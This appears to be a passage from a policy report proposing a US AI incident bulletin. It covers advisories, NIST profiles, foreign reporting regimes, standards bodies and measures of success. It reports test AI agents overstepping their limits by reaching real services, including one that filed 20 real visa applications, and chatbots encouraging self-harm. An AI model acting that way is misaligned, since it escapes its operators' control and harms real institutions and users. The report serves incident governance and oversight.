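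There is now one cause and an easy remedy, so the operator issues an advisory telling organisations to remove real addresses from practice copies, limit agents to listed websites, and crash the copy on purpose to see what the agent does. The operator also asks the 200 recipients whether they had the same weakness. Of the 120 who answer, 36 say yes. The true share is between 18%, if none of the 80 who did not answer had it, and 58%, if all of them did. Even 18% is a good reason to make the advice permanent.

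The operator sends the evidence to NIST without the companies' names. NIST can then do two things, at very different speeds.

The quick option is to link the advisory to the framework. NIST already does this in cybersecurity with "informative references", which connect other documents to the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework. NIST announced a guide to them in August in *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026). NIST, NSA and CISA also marked many of their October practices with codes from the Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that already uses it can see where those practices belong. The advisory could go under Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, which covers whether a system "can fail safely". This might take a few weeks and would not require revising the framework.

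The slow option is to add a suggested action to a profile: "Before testing an agent on a copy of an outside service, confirm that it cannot reach the real service. Then make the copy fail and confirm that the agent stops." NIST produced the generative AI profile within the 270 days that a presidential order allowed. The semiconductor profile had no such deadline. Its first draft came out in February 2025 and its second in December 2026, and it still isn't final. If the bulletin waited for a profile to change, its warnings would arrive after the models they concerned had been withdrawn.

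Once the action is in a profile, organisations can check themselves against it. The framework lets a user describe the current situation (a current profile) and the desired one (a target profile), then work on the differences. The pharmacy chain's version might have three lines.

| Question | Now | Target | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a test agent reach the real ordering site? | Yes, through the staff network | No | Network team, October |
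| Does the agent stop when the copy fails? | Nobody has checked | Yes, in 20 deliberate crashes out of 20 | Testing team, November |
| Who tells the bulletin if it doesn't stop? | Nobody | The security engineer on duty, within 72 hours | Head of security, October |

An agent that fails to stop one time in ten would still pass all twenty tests about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so an agent that can spend money should be tested more than twenty times. As with any self-assessment, a busy manager can also write "yes" in every box. A customer or a bank examiner who asks to see the test results would help more than a stricter form.

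### China, India and the rest

The United States isn't unusual in relying on a voluntary framework. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management initiatives remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The conference is a Chinese-led body and Chinese institutions wrote the report, but this finding doesn't favor any particular country.

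China published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Like the AI RMF, it is guidance. It calls for emergency plans and for developers, service providers and the authorities to share information about AI risks and threats. The difference is that Chinese companies already have strict legal duties to report cyber problems. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days.

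That system solves the problem of unreported incidents, at least in cybersecurity, but a government that is told about every software flaw can also exploit those flaws. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the vulnerability rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers find new ways to break into systems. An American bulletin would face the same suspicion if intelligence agencies could use its files.

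India is closer to the American position, but its government has been more explicit about wanting a database. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on voluntary measures and existing law, and recommend a national database of AI incidents. In January 2025, a government subcommittee had advised that the database shouldn't begin as a tool for penalising people who report. The one compulsory rule comes from India's cyber response agency, which since 2022 has required organisations to report certain incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. The bad dosing advice would therefore go to the voluntary database, while an attack that made the assistant leak prescriptions would fall under the six-hour rule.

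India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report that global risk management frameworks are "still immature", which is a fair description of the frameworks in all three countries. India's approach is the most useful model for an American bulletin because its national guidelines name the database instead of leaving each organisation to decide where to send its reports. The AI RMF could do the same with one added sentence.

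### Would a statute or a private scheme be better?

| | Framework with contracts | Statute | Private scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it could start | Within months | When Congress agrees | Some already run |
| Who must report | Those who sign or sell to the government | Whoever Congress names | Members, if their agreement requires it |
| New legal protection for reporters | None | As much as Congress grants | None |
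| Time needed to change a definition | Weeks for a reference, a year or more for a profile | Often years | Weeks |
| Main danger | Companies ignore it, or the White House rewrites it | Narrow definitions that nobody updates | Members decide what outsiders hear |

Carnegie Mellon University argued for mandatory reporting at the May workshop. Its *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggested a mandatory repository, under federal oversight, of first-hand, validated reports that could be investigated. It also suggested a reporting channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear, and a register that lists AI systems before anything goes wrong.

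The first idea addresses the worst weakness of the voluntary route, that the company with the most to hide can stay out. But a mandatory repository that supports investigations would need to be separate from the bulletin, for the reasons given in Wei and Heim's review of other industries. The second idea is close to what the bulletin would do anyway. The register would also be valuable for warnings, since an operator that knew which hospitals used which assistant could call them directly.

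Private schemes have the advantage of speed and technical skill. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum were exchanging jailbreaks while officials were still discussing what to call an incident. The White House also seems to like this approach. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Trump brought leading technology executives together in September to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. A private scheme could be an excellent source of reports for the bulletin but a poor replacement for it, because neither the forty pharmacies nor Services Australia belongs to these groups.

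The choice between the framework and a statute depends on why companies don't report now. If they are willing but have nowhere suitable to send a report, a profile and a phone number would fix much of the problem. If they fear lawsuits or would rather keep quiet, only Congress can change that. The Medicare case looks like both, since OpenAI waited a month and then wrote to a general inbox.

The framework route can start without Congress, so it makes sense to start there and use the first two years of reports to find out which problem is bigger. Congress could meanwhile pass a short law with only what a framework can't supply: secrecy for reports, a ban on using them as evidence against the reporter, and several years of funding. The law should leave the definitions to the latest version of the profile, because nobody in 2024 would have thought to define a control incident. The secrecy promise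 should be in the law itself, since a company that reports in confidence needs to know that the next revision of the framework won't cancel it.

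## Feeding formal standards and drawing on them

A profile of NIST's framework is still advice from one government agency. A formal standard is a document that experts agree on through a recognised standards body, and auditors can check organisations against some standards. The bulletin's operator can save work by adopting existing standards. It could also tell standards committees which safeguards are failing, but committees work so slowly that each lesson needs to be recorded somewhere else until a standard includes it.

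| | Notice | Framework profile | Formal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The operator's analysts | NIST, with public comments | Experts, many of them from companies |
| Who approves it | Two people on the staff | NIST | Usually a vote of national standards bodies |
| How long it takes | Hours or days | About a year | Two to four years |
| Who checks conformity | Nobody | The organisation itself, or a customer who asks | An outside auditor, or the company itself |

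The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee. A draft passes its main ballot if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

ISO/IEC 25870, a draft standard on what an AI incident report should contain, shows how long a formal standard can take. Work began in July 2025, after the OECD asked the committee to turn the OECD's reporting framework into a standard. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris's slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, gives October 2027 as the target for publication. The text was then a working draft, with three more drafts to come before publication.

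European standards can carry more legal weight. The European Commission asks standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that supports a law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the text and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits the standard's reference to the EU's Official Journal. Regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law, unless they can show otherwise.

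| Document | Public starting point | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61 revision 3 | First draft, April 2024 | April 2025 | 12 |
| First standard for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | Commission's request, February 2025 | November 2026 | 21 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Start of project, July 2025 | October 2027 (target) | 27 |
| EN 18286, the first standard for the EU AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 |

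### Borrowing from security standards

| Standard | What it gives the bulletin | Where AI events don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 | How a supplier receives reports of vulnerabilities and publishes advisories | Bad behaviour that isn't a vulnerability |
| ISO/IEC 30111 | How a supplier checks a report and prepares a fix | Models that nobody can fully fix |
| SP 800-61 and the Cybersecurity Framework | A shared vocabulary for preparing, detecting, responding and recovering | Harm without a security breach |
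| CSAF, for advisories | Notices that software can read | An agent's tools and permissions |
| STIX, for threats | Descriptions of attackers and their methods | Events with no attacker |

When developers sign the participation agreement, the operator could ask them to follow ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111. It would then know whom to call about a leak and what should happen next, without negotiating a procedure with each company.

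NIST (2025) wrote the latest SP 800-61 as a profile of its Cybersecurity Framework, so the two already fit together. But the framework's codes don't cover everything in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. The advice to restrict agents to a list of approved network addresses has the code PR.IR-01, and the advice on stopping an agent quickly has RS.MI-01. The advice to tell agents the limits of their task has no code, perhaps because conventional software, such as a firewall, doesn't need its limits explained to it.

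The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is the most immediately useful exchange format. The industry consortium OASIS developed it, and it became an ISO/IEC standard in 2025. A CSAF file lists products and versions, and marks each as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Suppose the first notice about the prescription leak marks version 3.1 of the assistant as affected and version 3.0 as under investigation. When the developer finds that 3.0 leaks too, the operator changes one entry and issues version 2 of the file. Software at each pharmacy can check the file against a list of the products the pharmacy uses, so the warning doesn't depend on someone noticing an email.

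CSAF can also carry a notice about an event with no CVE number, but most of the advice then goes into free text that software can't act on. STIX is a worse fit for control incidents. It has detailed entries for attackers, malware and methods, but version 2.1 has only a placeholder for incidents, with little more than a name and a description. An analyst who recorded the visa applications in STIX might have to list Anthropic's model as a "threat actor", which would mislead recipients.

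Several groups are trying to fill these gaps. In March 2026 ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the first of three planned parts. It sets out a directory of databases, specifications and other resources, and anyone can copy or extend the directory. Each entry needs only a version number, a type, a name, an address and a contact, so the bulletin's staff could list it in a few minutes. The directory is clearly at an early stage, since the address in the sample entry for ETSI's own list of resources ends in "[TBD]".

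ETSI found that people working on AI safety need different information from those working on AI security, and plans a separate security record. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI site, likewise warns that the OECD framework lacks information that security teams need. Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose another format in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* because they consider existing databases too coarse and inconsistent.

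ISO and ETSI also classify near misses differently, although both build on the OECD's work. Garris's ISO draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", and a note includes near misses. ETSI calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". If a customer asks the pharmacist before taking a double dose, that is an incident under ISO's draft and a hazard under ETSI's specification. The bulletin should therefore record separately whether harm happened and whether it could have, and translate the entry into either format on request.

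Neither document would replace the bulletin's own rules. ISO's draft has 36 data elements, but by design it leaves out who should report which events to whom.

### AI standards at the end of 2026

| Standard | Purpose | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI inside an organisation | Published in 2023; companies can get certificates |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | Published in 2023; a European standard since 2024 |
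| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers of high-risk AI | Published in July; in the Official Journal since 14 October |
| Other standards for the EU AI Act | Risk management, cybersecurity, logging and more | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging events in AI systems | Final draft |
| NIST zero draft on documentation | What to publish about models and datasets | First full draft in July; comments closed on 16 September |
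| NIST zero draft on testing | A general approach to testing AI | Outline |

The European standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly for that reason, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and relies on its code of practice instead. The standards for high-risk systems may therefore do little about the agent failures of 2026, which involved general-purpose models during tests.

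EN 18286 matters to the bulletin because it supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for reporting serious incidents. The ETSI document reproduces the reporting rules, including one that could conflict with an urgent alert. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. A developer that changes its model at once in response to an alert might destroy evidence of the cause. The bulletin's operator should usually advise developers to cut the system's access first, then save a copy and the logs, notify the authority, and only then change the model.

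Evidence about which controls fail is the most valuable thing the bulletin could give these committees. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on communicating incidents to users, and the bulletin could show how often certified companies fail to follow it. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on assessing risks, and real cases would help its readers judge how likely a failure is. For the logging standard, investigators could list the records they wanted and couldn't find.

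Raw counts of failures would mislead a committee, though. Suppose 200 organisations restrict their test agents to approved websites, and 20 of them report an escape. Another 20 organisations rely only on written instructions to the agent, and eight report an escape. The restriction appears in more reports, but it failed at 10% of the organisations that used it, while instructions failed at 40%. To calculate these rates, the operator would need to ask all recipients which controls they use, including recipients that have had no failures.

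NIST's zero drafts are probably the easiest way to get such evidence to a committee. NIST asks the public what a standard should cover, releases an outline and a draft, revises them, and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. Anyone can comment, and the comments become part of the public record. This should save a committee some early work, but the committee can still rewrite the text. No zero draft has gone through the whole process, so nobody knows how much time it saves. The testing draft won't focus on particular methods, so a lesson about isolating test agents may need a draft of its own.

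### From notice to standard

The bulletin should be able to issue warnings without waiting for a standards committee, but one unusual event shouldn't be enough for the committee to write a rule. The bulletin could use four steps, each with a published threshold. The threshold numbers are suggestions.

| Step | Who issues it | Threshold | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Operator | It passes the four-question inclusion test | When the problem is over |
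| Interim guidance | NIST, with the operator | Similar reports from three unconnected organisations, or one very serious event, and a plausible remedy | After 12 months, unless NIST renews it |
| Profile | NIST | Six months of use, with at least 16 of the first 20 organisations to report results saying the remedy worked | At the next revision |
| Proposal to a standards committee | NIST | The remedy works on systems from three developers and doesn't depend on a particular product or model | When the committee accepts or rejects it |

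If a remedy worked at only half of organisations, it would have about a 0.6% chance of succeeding at 16 or more out of 20. This assumes the 20 are typical. Organisations where the remedy worked may be more willing to respond, so the operator should choose the 20 before anyone knows the results.

The visa applications show how long the path would be. Apart from the advisory, the dates through mid-October 2026 are real, and the later ones are projected from the speeds above.

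| Date | Event | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| May and August 2026 | An agent under test files 20 visa applications | Yes |
| 9 October 2026 | Anthropic makes the case public | Yes |
| 15 October 2026 | The bulletin issues an advisory, within three working days | No, there was no bulletin |
| Mid-October 2026 | Federal guidance recommends restricting agents to approved addresses | Yes |
| June 2027 | NIST drafts a profile, after 20 organisations have reported results | Projected |
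| June 2028 | NIST finishes the profile, at the speed of SP 800-61 | Projected |
| September 2028 | NIST sends a proposal to the ISO/IEC committee, which accepts it | Projected |
| December 2030 | The standard comes out, at the speed of ISO/IEC 25870 | Projected |

The federal key practices served as interim guidance in this case, though the agencies probably started on them before Anthropic's disclosure. The case would also have met the three-organisation threshold, because agents reached real systems in Trajectory Labs' test and in the outside laboratory's test of Gemini as well.

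AI can change a lot in four years, so the proposal should contain only advice that is likely to stay valid. For example, "Show that a test cannot affect a real institution, even when part of the test setup fails" should still make sense in 2030, while "Restrict agents to approved addresses" may be poor advice for the agents of that time. NIST could also send the proposal in June 2027, alongside the draft profile, and a standard might then be ready by September 2029. The committee would be working from advice that NIST might still change, but that seems acceptable to save 15 months.

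### Contracts, certificates and committee seats

*A notice can become a requirement without anyone voting on it.* A hospital's lawyer might copy an advisory into every supplier contract, and suppliers would then have to obey advice that two analysts wrote in an afternoon. It might also be out of date by the time anyone enforced it. Careful wording helps. ETSI's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and they ban "must" except in quotations. The operator could use "should" throughout, put an expiry date on each notice, and state that other measures may work as well.

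As with a profile, a court could still ask why a company ignored the advice in a notice, and the operator shouldn't try to prevent that. The question is fair to a company that never opened the notice, and a company that chose a different safeguard could explain its reasons to the court.

*A certificate can remain valid after the evidence for it is out of date.* An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, and an auditor checks the company at least once a year. If a notice comes out a week after the auditor's visit, the auditor might not look at the problem for most of a year, while the company keeps showing customers its certificate.

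AI certifiers could commit in their contracts to act on public notices about the products of companies they certify. The EU's Court of Justice set out a similar principle for medical devices in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, and in 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The court held that a certifier of medical devices has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must act on evidence that a device may not comply. The ruling doesn't cover AI, but a public notice about a certified company's product is the same sort of evidence.

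When a notice concerns a certified company's product, the company should have ten working days to tell its certifier about the notice and what it has done in response. The certifier could then accept the response, make an extra visit or suspend the certificate. Certifiers of workplace safety systems already require companies to tell them promptly about serious incidents.

A certifier shouldn't automatically suspend a company's certificate when the company reports a leak. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, and finding, reporting and fixing its own leak is decent evidence that its management works. Automatic suspension would also discourage companies from reporting. The certifier should work only from the public notice.

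If ten companies follow EN 18286 faithfully and all miss the same kind of failure, the standard itself may be at fault, and suspending their certificates would achieve little. An EU member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict its reference in the Official Journal. The bulletin's notices could supply evidence for an objection.

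*Companies with committee seats can influence what counts as an incident.* A developer that doesn't want to report near misses could send an engineer to argue for a definition limited to actual harm. Outsiders may not find out in time, because ongoing European projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked their AI committee to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS notes that several committee members warned the faster process could undermine consensus.

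The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has taken up this worry. According to an Ombudsman document, a complainant had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

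Companies haven't so far narrowed ISO's draft definition, which includes near misses. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and trade unions attend the committee's meetings. Taking part doesn't mean having equal influence, however, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years and most charities can't. Excluding companies would be worse than this imbalance, because their engineers know which controls are practical.

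The bulletin's best protection is to keep its own definition of an incident rather than automatically adopt a committee's. The operator should also publish how many of the bulletin's reports a proposed definition would exclude. If a committee's draft would exclude 90 of 300 reports, including the one about the visa forms, the committee's members would have to defend that choice in public.

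## Judging whether the bulletin works

If the bulletin receives 300 reports in its first year and 900 in its second, the increase alone would not show whether the bulletin is succeeding or whether there is an AI crisis. Reports can triple because AI systems are doing more harm, because more people are using them, or because companies have become more willing to admit mistakes.

### Reports triple while use grows tenfold

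Take one type of event, a pharmacy's AI assistant recommending a dangerous dose. These figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Conversations about doses | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 20 | 6 |

The rate in year 2 is 30% of the rate in year 1. Small counts vary by chance, so the estimate needs a range. If the events are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(1/20 + 1/60) ≈ 0.26, which gives a 95% range of 18% to 50%. The rate of reports has very probably fallen by half or more. But if there had been two reports in year 1 and six in year 2, the range would be roughly 6% to 149%, and nobody could tell whether the rate had fallen or risen. A bulletin that gets a few dozen serious reports a year will often have this problem.

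The range also doesn't account for changes in how candidly people report. The same 60 reports could mean that the assistant is no safer or that its true rate of dangerous answers fell by 90%. If people reported 10% of dangerous answers in year 1 but only 3% in year 2, the true rate was 200 per million conversations in both years. If reporting instead rose from 10% to 30%, the true rate fell from 200 to 20.

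So the operator needs to know how much people use these systems and what share of events they report. The participation agreement could ask developers for rounded quarterly figures on use. To estimate the share, the operator can compare two lists of incidents, much as ecologists compare two catches to estimate a fish population. Suppose the bulletin lists 40 incidents, a press-based database lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The bulletin then includes 12 of the database's 30, or 40%. If the lists are independent, it also includes about 40% of all incidents, so there were about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. Dramatic incidents are more likely to reach both lists, so the real total is probably higher.

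### Monitoring AI incidents like a disease

Public health agencies have long worked with incomplete case counts, and two research teams adapted the agencies' methods to AI in 2026. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separately estimate harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur), then compare how fast each has grown.

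An analyst starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. To answer it, the analyst uses direct measurements if they exist, combines partial sources if they don't, and relies on expert judgement if neither is available. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a hundredfold, the analyst gives no answer. Otherwise, the analyst uses the two trends to assign one of four labels.

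| Label | Harm per use | Use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Steady or rising | Act urgently |
| Mitigating | Steady or falling | Rising | Keep watching |
| Concentrating | Steady or rising | Falling | Protect those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Steady or falling | Continue |

Mengesha and colleagues' main test concerned Americans who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share of conversations that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number rose by two-thirds. The method gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to no clear answer.

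Counts from news-based databases give a very different impression. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. In the OECD's monitor they rose from eight to 77, but the researchers found three individual cases among those 77 after removing duplicates and general articles.

The "mitigating" label is less certain than it looks, though. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's published rate of bad responses for ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots behaved the same way. The whole improvement therefore depends on one company's measurements of its own product. The method also couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't report their failed attempts.

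In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They adjust incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. They could check their method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision and the miles driven.

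The press-based record was almost useless as a guide to California's, because their monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch arises because California counts minor scrapes that no journalist would cover, but an operator that judged AI safety from news stories would have the same problem. Incidents per million miles appeared to decline, although a trend that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

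Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics should inform a panel of experts who know the technology. That seems right, but they demonstrated it using their own reasoning about when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California, so nobody has yet shown that an independent panel would do well. The bulletin could test one cheaply by asking it to judge three or four types of incident each year and publish its reasons.

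### The medical-device database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database called MAUDE of suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report to it, and doctors and patients may. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists the database's main weaknesses, which include under-reporting, "stimulated" reporting (for example, a burst of reports after publicity) and the lack of a count of devices in use.

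*An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* shows how uncertain a rate is without that total. The researchers found 1,016 adverse events involving magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children's spines. They knew of 3,000 patients by 2019 and guessed that another 3,000 had received the rods since, so they estimated about one event for every six children. If another 9,000 had received them, the rate would be about one for every twelve.

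The public database also left out much of what the FDA knew. For about two decades, the agency let some manufacturers send summaries of familiar problems to an internal database instead. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database had fewer than 100 reports for 2016, while the internal one had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked only the public database would have thought the staplers very safe. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of 5.7 million incidents. The bulletin's annual report would guard against this kind of false impression by giving the number of entries withheld.

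A cluster of reports in MAUDE can give investigators a reason to examine a device, but it can't prove that the device caused the injuries. The database also can't show that reporting has made devices safer, because there is no comparable group of devices without reporting. Aviation's reporting system has a similar problem.

### Crash reports for automated driving

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered named companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that about 110 companies will send 9,574 reports a year. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. It doesn't collect mileage through the order, so nobody can use the reports alone to rank companies by safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*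 adds that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them.

These reports are still better evidence of an effect than the device database, because people can trace some problems from crash to repair. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to fix software that could make them change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) wrote that NHTSA had used data from the order to encourage several earlier voluntary recalls.

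Avride said that its incidents had been falling relative to mileage. If so, a dangerous defect existed while the rate was falling, and a regulator that watched only the rate would have missed it. The bulletin should track both incident rates and dangerous defects.

The Avride case can't show that NHTSA would have missed the problem without the order, since the agency also reads complaints and news reports. The case is also weak evidence of what reporting achieves when no regulator can act on the reports, because NHTSA can investigate a company and require a recall, while the bulletin can only advise.

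A count can also change for administrative reasons. In June 2025 NHTSA changed the order to stop requiring reports of some minor crashes, so totals before and after that date aren't comparable. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that the new version doesn't meaningfully address under-reporting by companies. If the bulletin changes its definition of a near miss, it should classify a sample of reports under both definitions for a few months.

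### Does CISA's list speed up repairs?

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is the closest comparison, because most of its readers are free to ignore it. CISA began the list in November 2021 and gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing each flaw, while everyone else can use it as a warning.

Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) found that organisations fixed half of the listed flaws it detected within 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. But Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* explains that CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it and a remedy exists. Organisations would probably fix such flaws faster even without the list. The gap also depends on severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not they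 were listed.

Binding deadlines seem to help. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog listed flaws* reports that federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix listed flaws on time, and that 40% of those other organisations met the deadlines even though they didn't have to. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, so the deadlines may not explain the whole gap. The 40% is encouraging for a voluntary bulletin, though some of those organisations would have met the deadlines without seeing the list.

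Comparing repair times before and after a warning service opens also wouldn't show whether the service works. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year. If a bulletin had opened that year, this comparison would have made it look harmful.

Getting information out faster isn't enough. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that the average delay between reserving a CVE number for a critical flaw and disclosing the flaw had fallen to about 33 days by 2024. The median time to fix one was still 1,668 days, more than four and a half years.

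The dates used to measure speed can be misleading. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to measure how long attackers use software flaws before a fix exists. Most of the "exploitation dates" they found were the dates on which someone had added the flaw to a catalogue. In their first measurement, 40% of the dates came from a tool that recorded the publication of attack code as an actual attack. The bulletin's operator should record who supplied each date and how they knew it, or its figures on speed will be unreliable.

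The operator could learn more from a small experiment that withholds no warnings. It would send an advisory to 200 organisations and also phone 100 of them, chosen at random. If 60 of the organisations it phoned followed the advice within a week, compared with 40 of the others, the calls would have raised the share following the advice by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points. This would measure the effect of the phone calls, not of the whole bulletin, but it would provide evidence of cause and effect that the operator could collect in the first year.

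### Six measures with targets

US federal cyber programmes have a poor record of checking whether information sharing helps. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director identify outcome-oriented measures of information sharing. According to *GAO Calls for Better Info-Sharing by ONCD and CISA After Cyberattacks*, published by the law firm Wiley, the office agreed with the findings but objected to the recommendation because it had no existing way to measure outcomes. GAO replied that identifying such measures was feasible.

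Outcomes, such as the number of pharmacies that cut off a leaking assistant because of a notice, take more work to measure than outputs, such as the number of notices sent. The bulletin could start with these six measures, which have suggested targets for the end of the second year.

| Measure | How to count it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to notice | For urgent alerts, separate the reporter's delay from the operator's | Reporter: median of 72 hours. Operator: same day for 90% of alerts |
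| Notices acted on | A week after an urgent alert, phone 50 recipients chosen at random | 60% have followed the advice or confirmed they don't need to |
| Repeat incidents | Count incidents of a type the bulletin warned about at least 60 days earlier | Half as common among recipients as among similar organisations outside the bulletin |
| Incidents first learned of from the press | Compare serious public incidents with the inbox | Under 25% |
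| False or withdrawn notices | Count notices that the operator withdrew or whose main advice was wrong | Under 5% |
| Participation by small firms | Count reports from organisations with fewer than 100 staff | At least 20% of reports |

An operator can meet some of these targets by doing its job badly. It can improve its measured speed by calling fewer notices urgent, and avoid withdrawals by waiting to publish until it is certain. If it withdraws nothing in two years, it is probably waiting too long. The auditor should therefore read the measures together and calculate them from the original records.

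The number of repeat incidents is the closest measure of harm prevented, but also the easiest to misread. Organisations that join a bulletin may be more careful than others, which would make the bulletin look more effective than it is. They may also look harder for a problem after reading about it, and so report more repeats. The auditor could compare organisations of similar size that joined a few months apart, which would partly correct for the difference in care but not for the extra reporting.

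The phone survey will give only a rough estimate. If 30 of 50 recipients have acted, the true share is probably between 46% and 74%. That is precise enough to distinguish a notice most people followed from one most people ignored.

### Early signs of failure

| Failure | Early sign | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The largest developers fall silent | One that averaged two reports a quarter sends none for half a year | Call its safety team and ask what changed |
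| Companies send trivial reports to satisfy a duty | Reports bunch up before deadlines, and fewer lead to a notice or a question | Drop the categories that never lead to anything |
| Recipients stop reading | Fewer of them answer each successive alert | Send fewer alerts |
| One agency's interests take over | Notices match that agency's priorities much more closely than the incoming reports do | Have the auditor review rejected reports |

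A developer may send no reports for a quarter or more by chance. If its reports arrive independently at an average of two a quarter, the chance of none in a given quarter is about 14%, and the chance of none in both that quarter and the next is about 2%. Two quarters without a report justify calling the developer, but not accusing it of withholding reports, because it may have stopped running the type of test that caused the incidents.

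Companies are likely to file trivial reports if a contract or a law requires them to report. NHTSA found that reports of minor "fender benders" were less likely to give it anything to act on, and it also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes. The bulletin has to be more careful than NHTSA about what it drops, since a near miss can look trivial until a second company reports a similar one.

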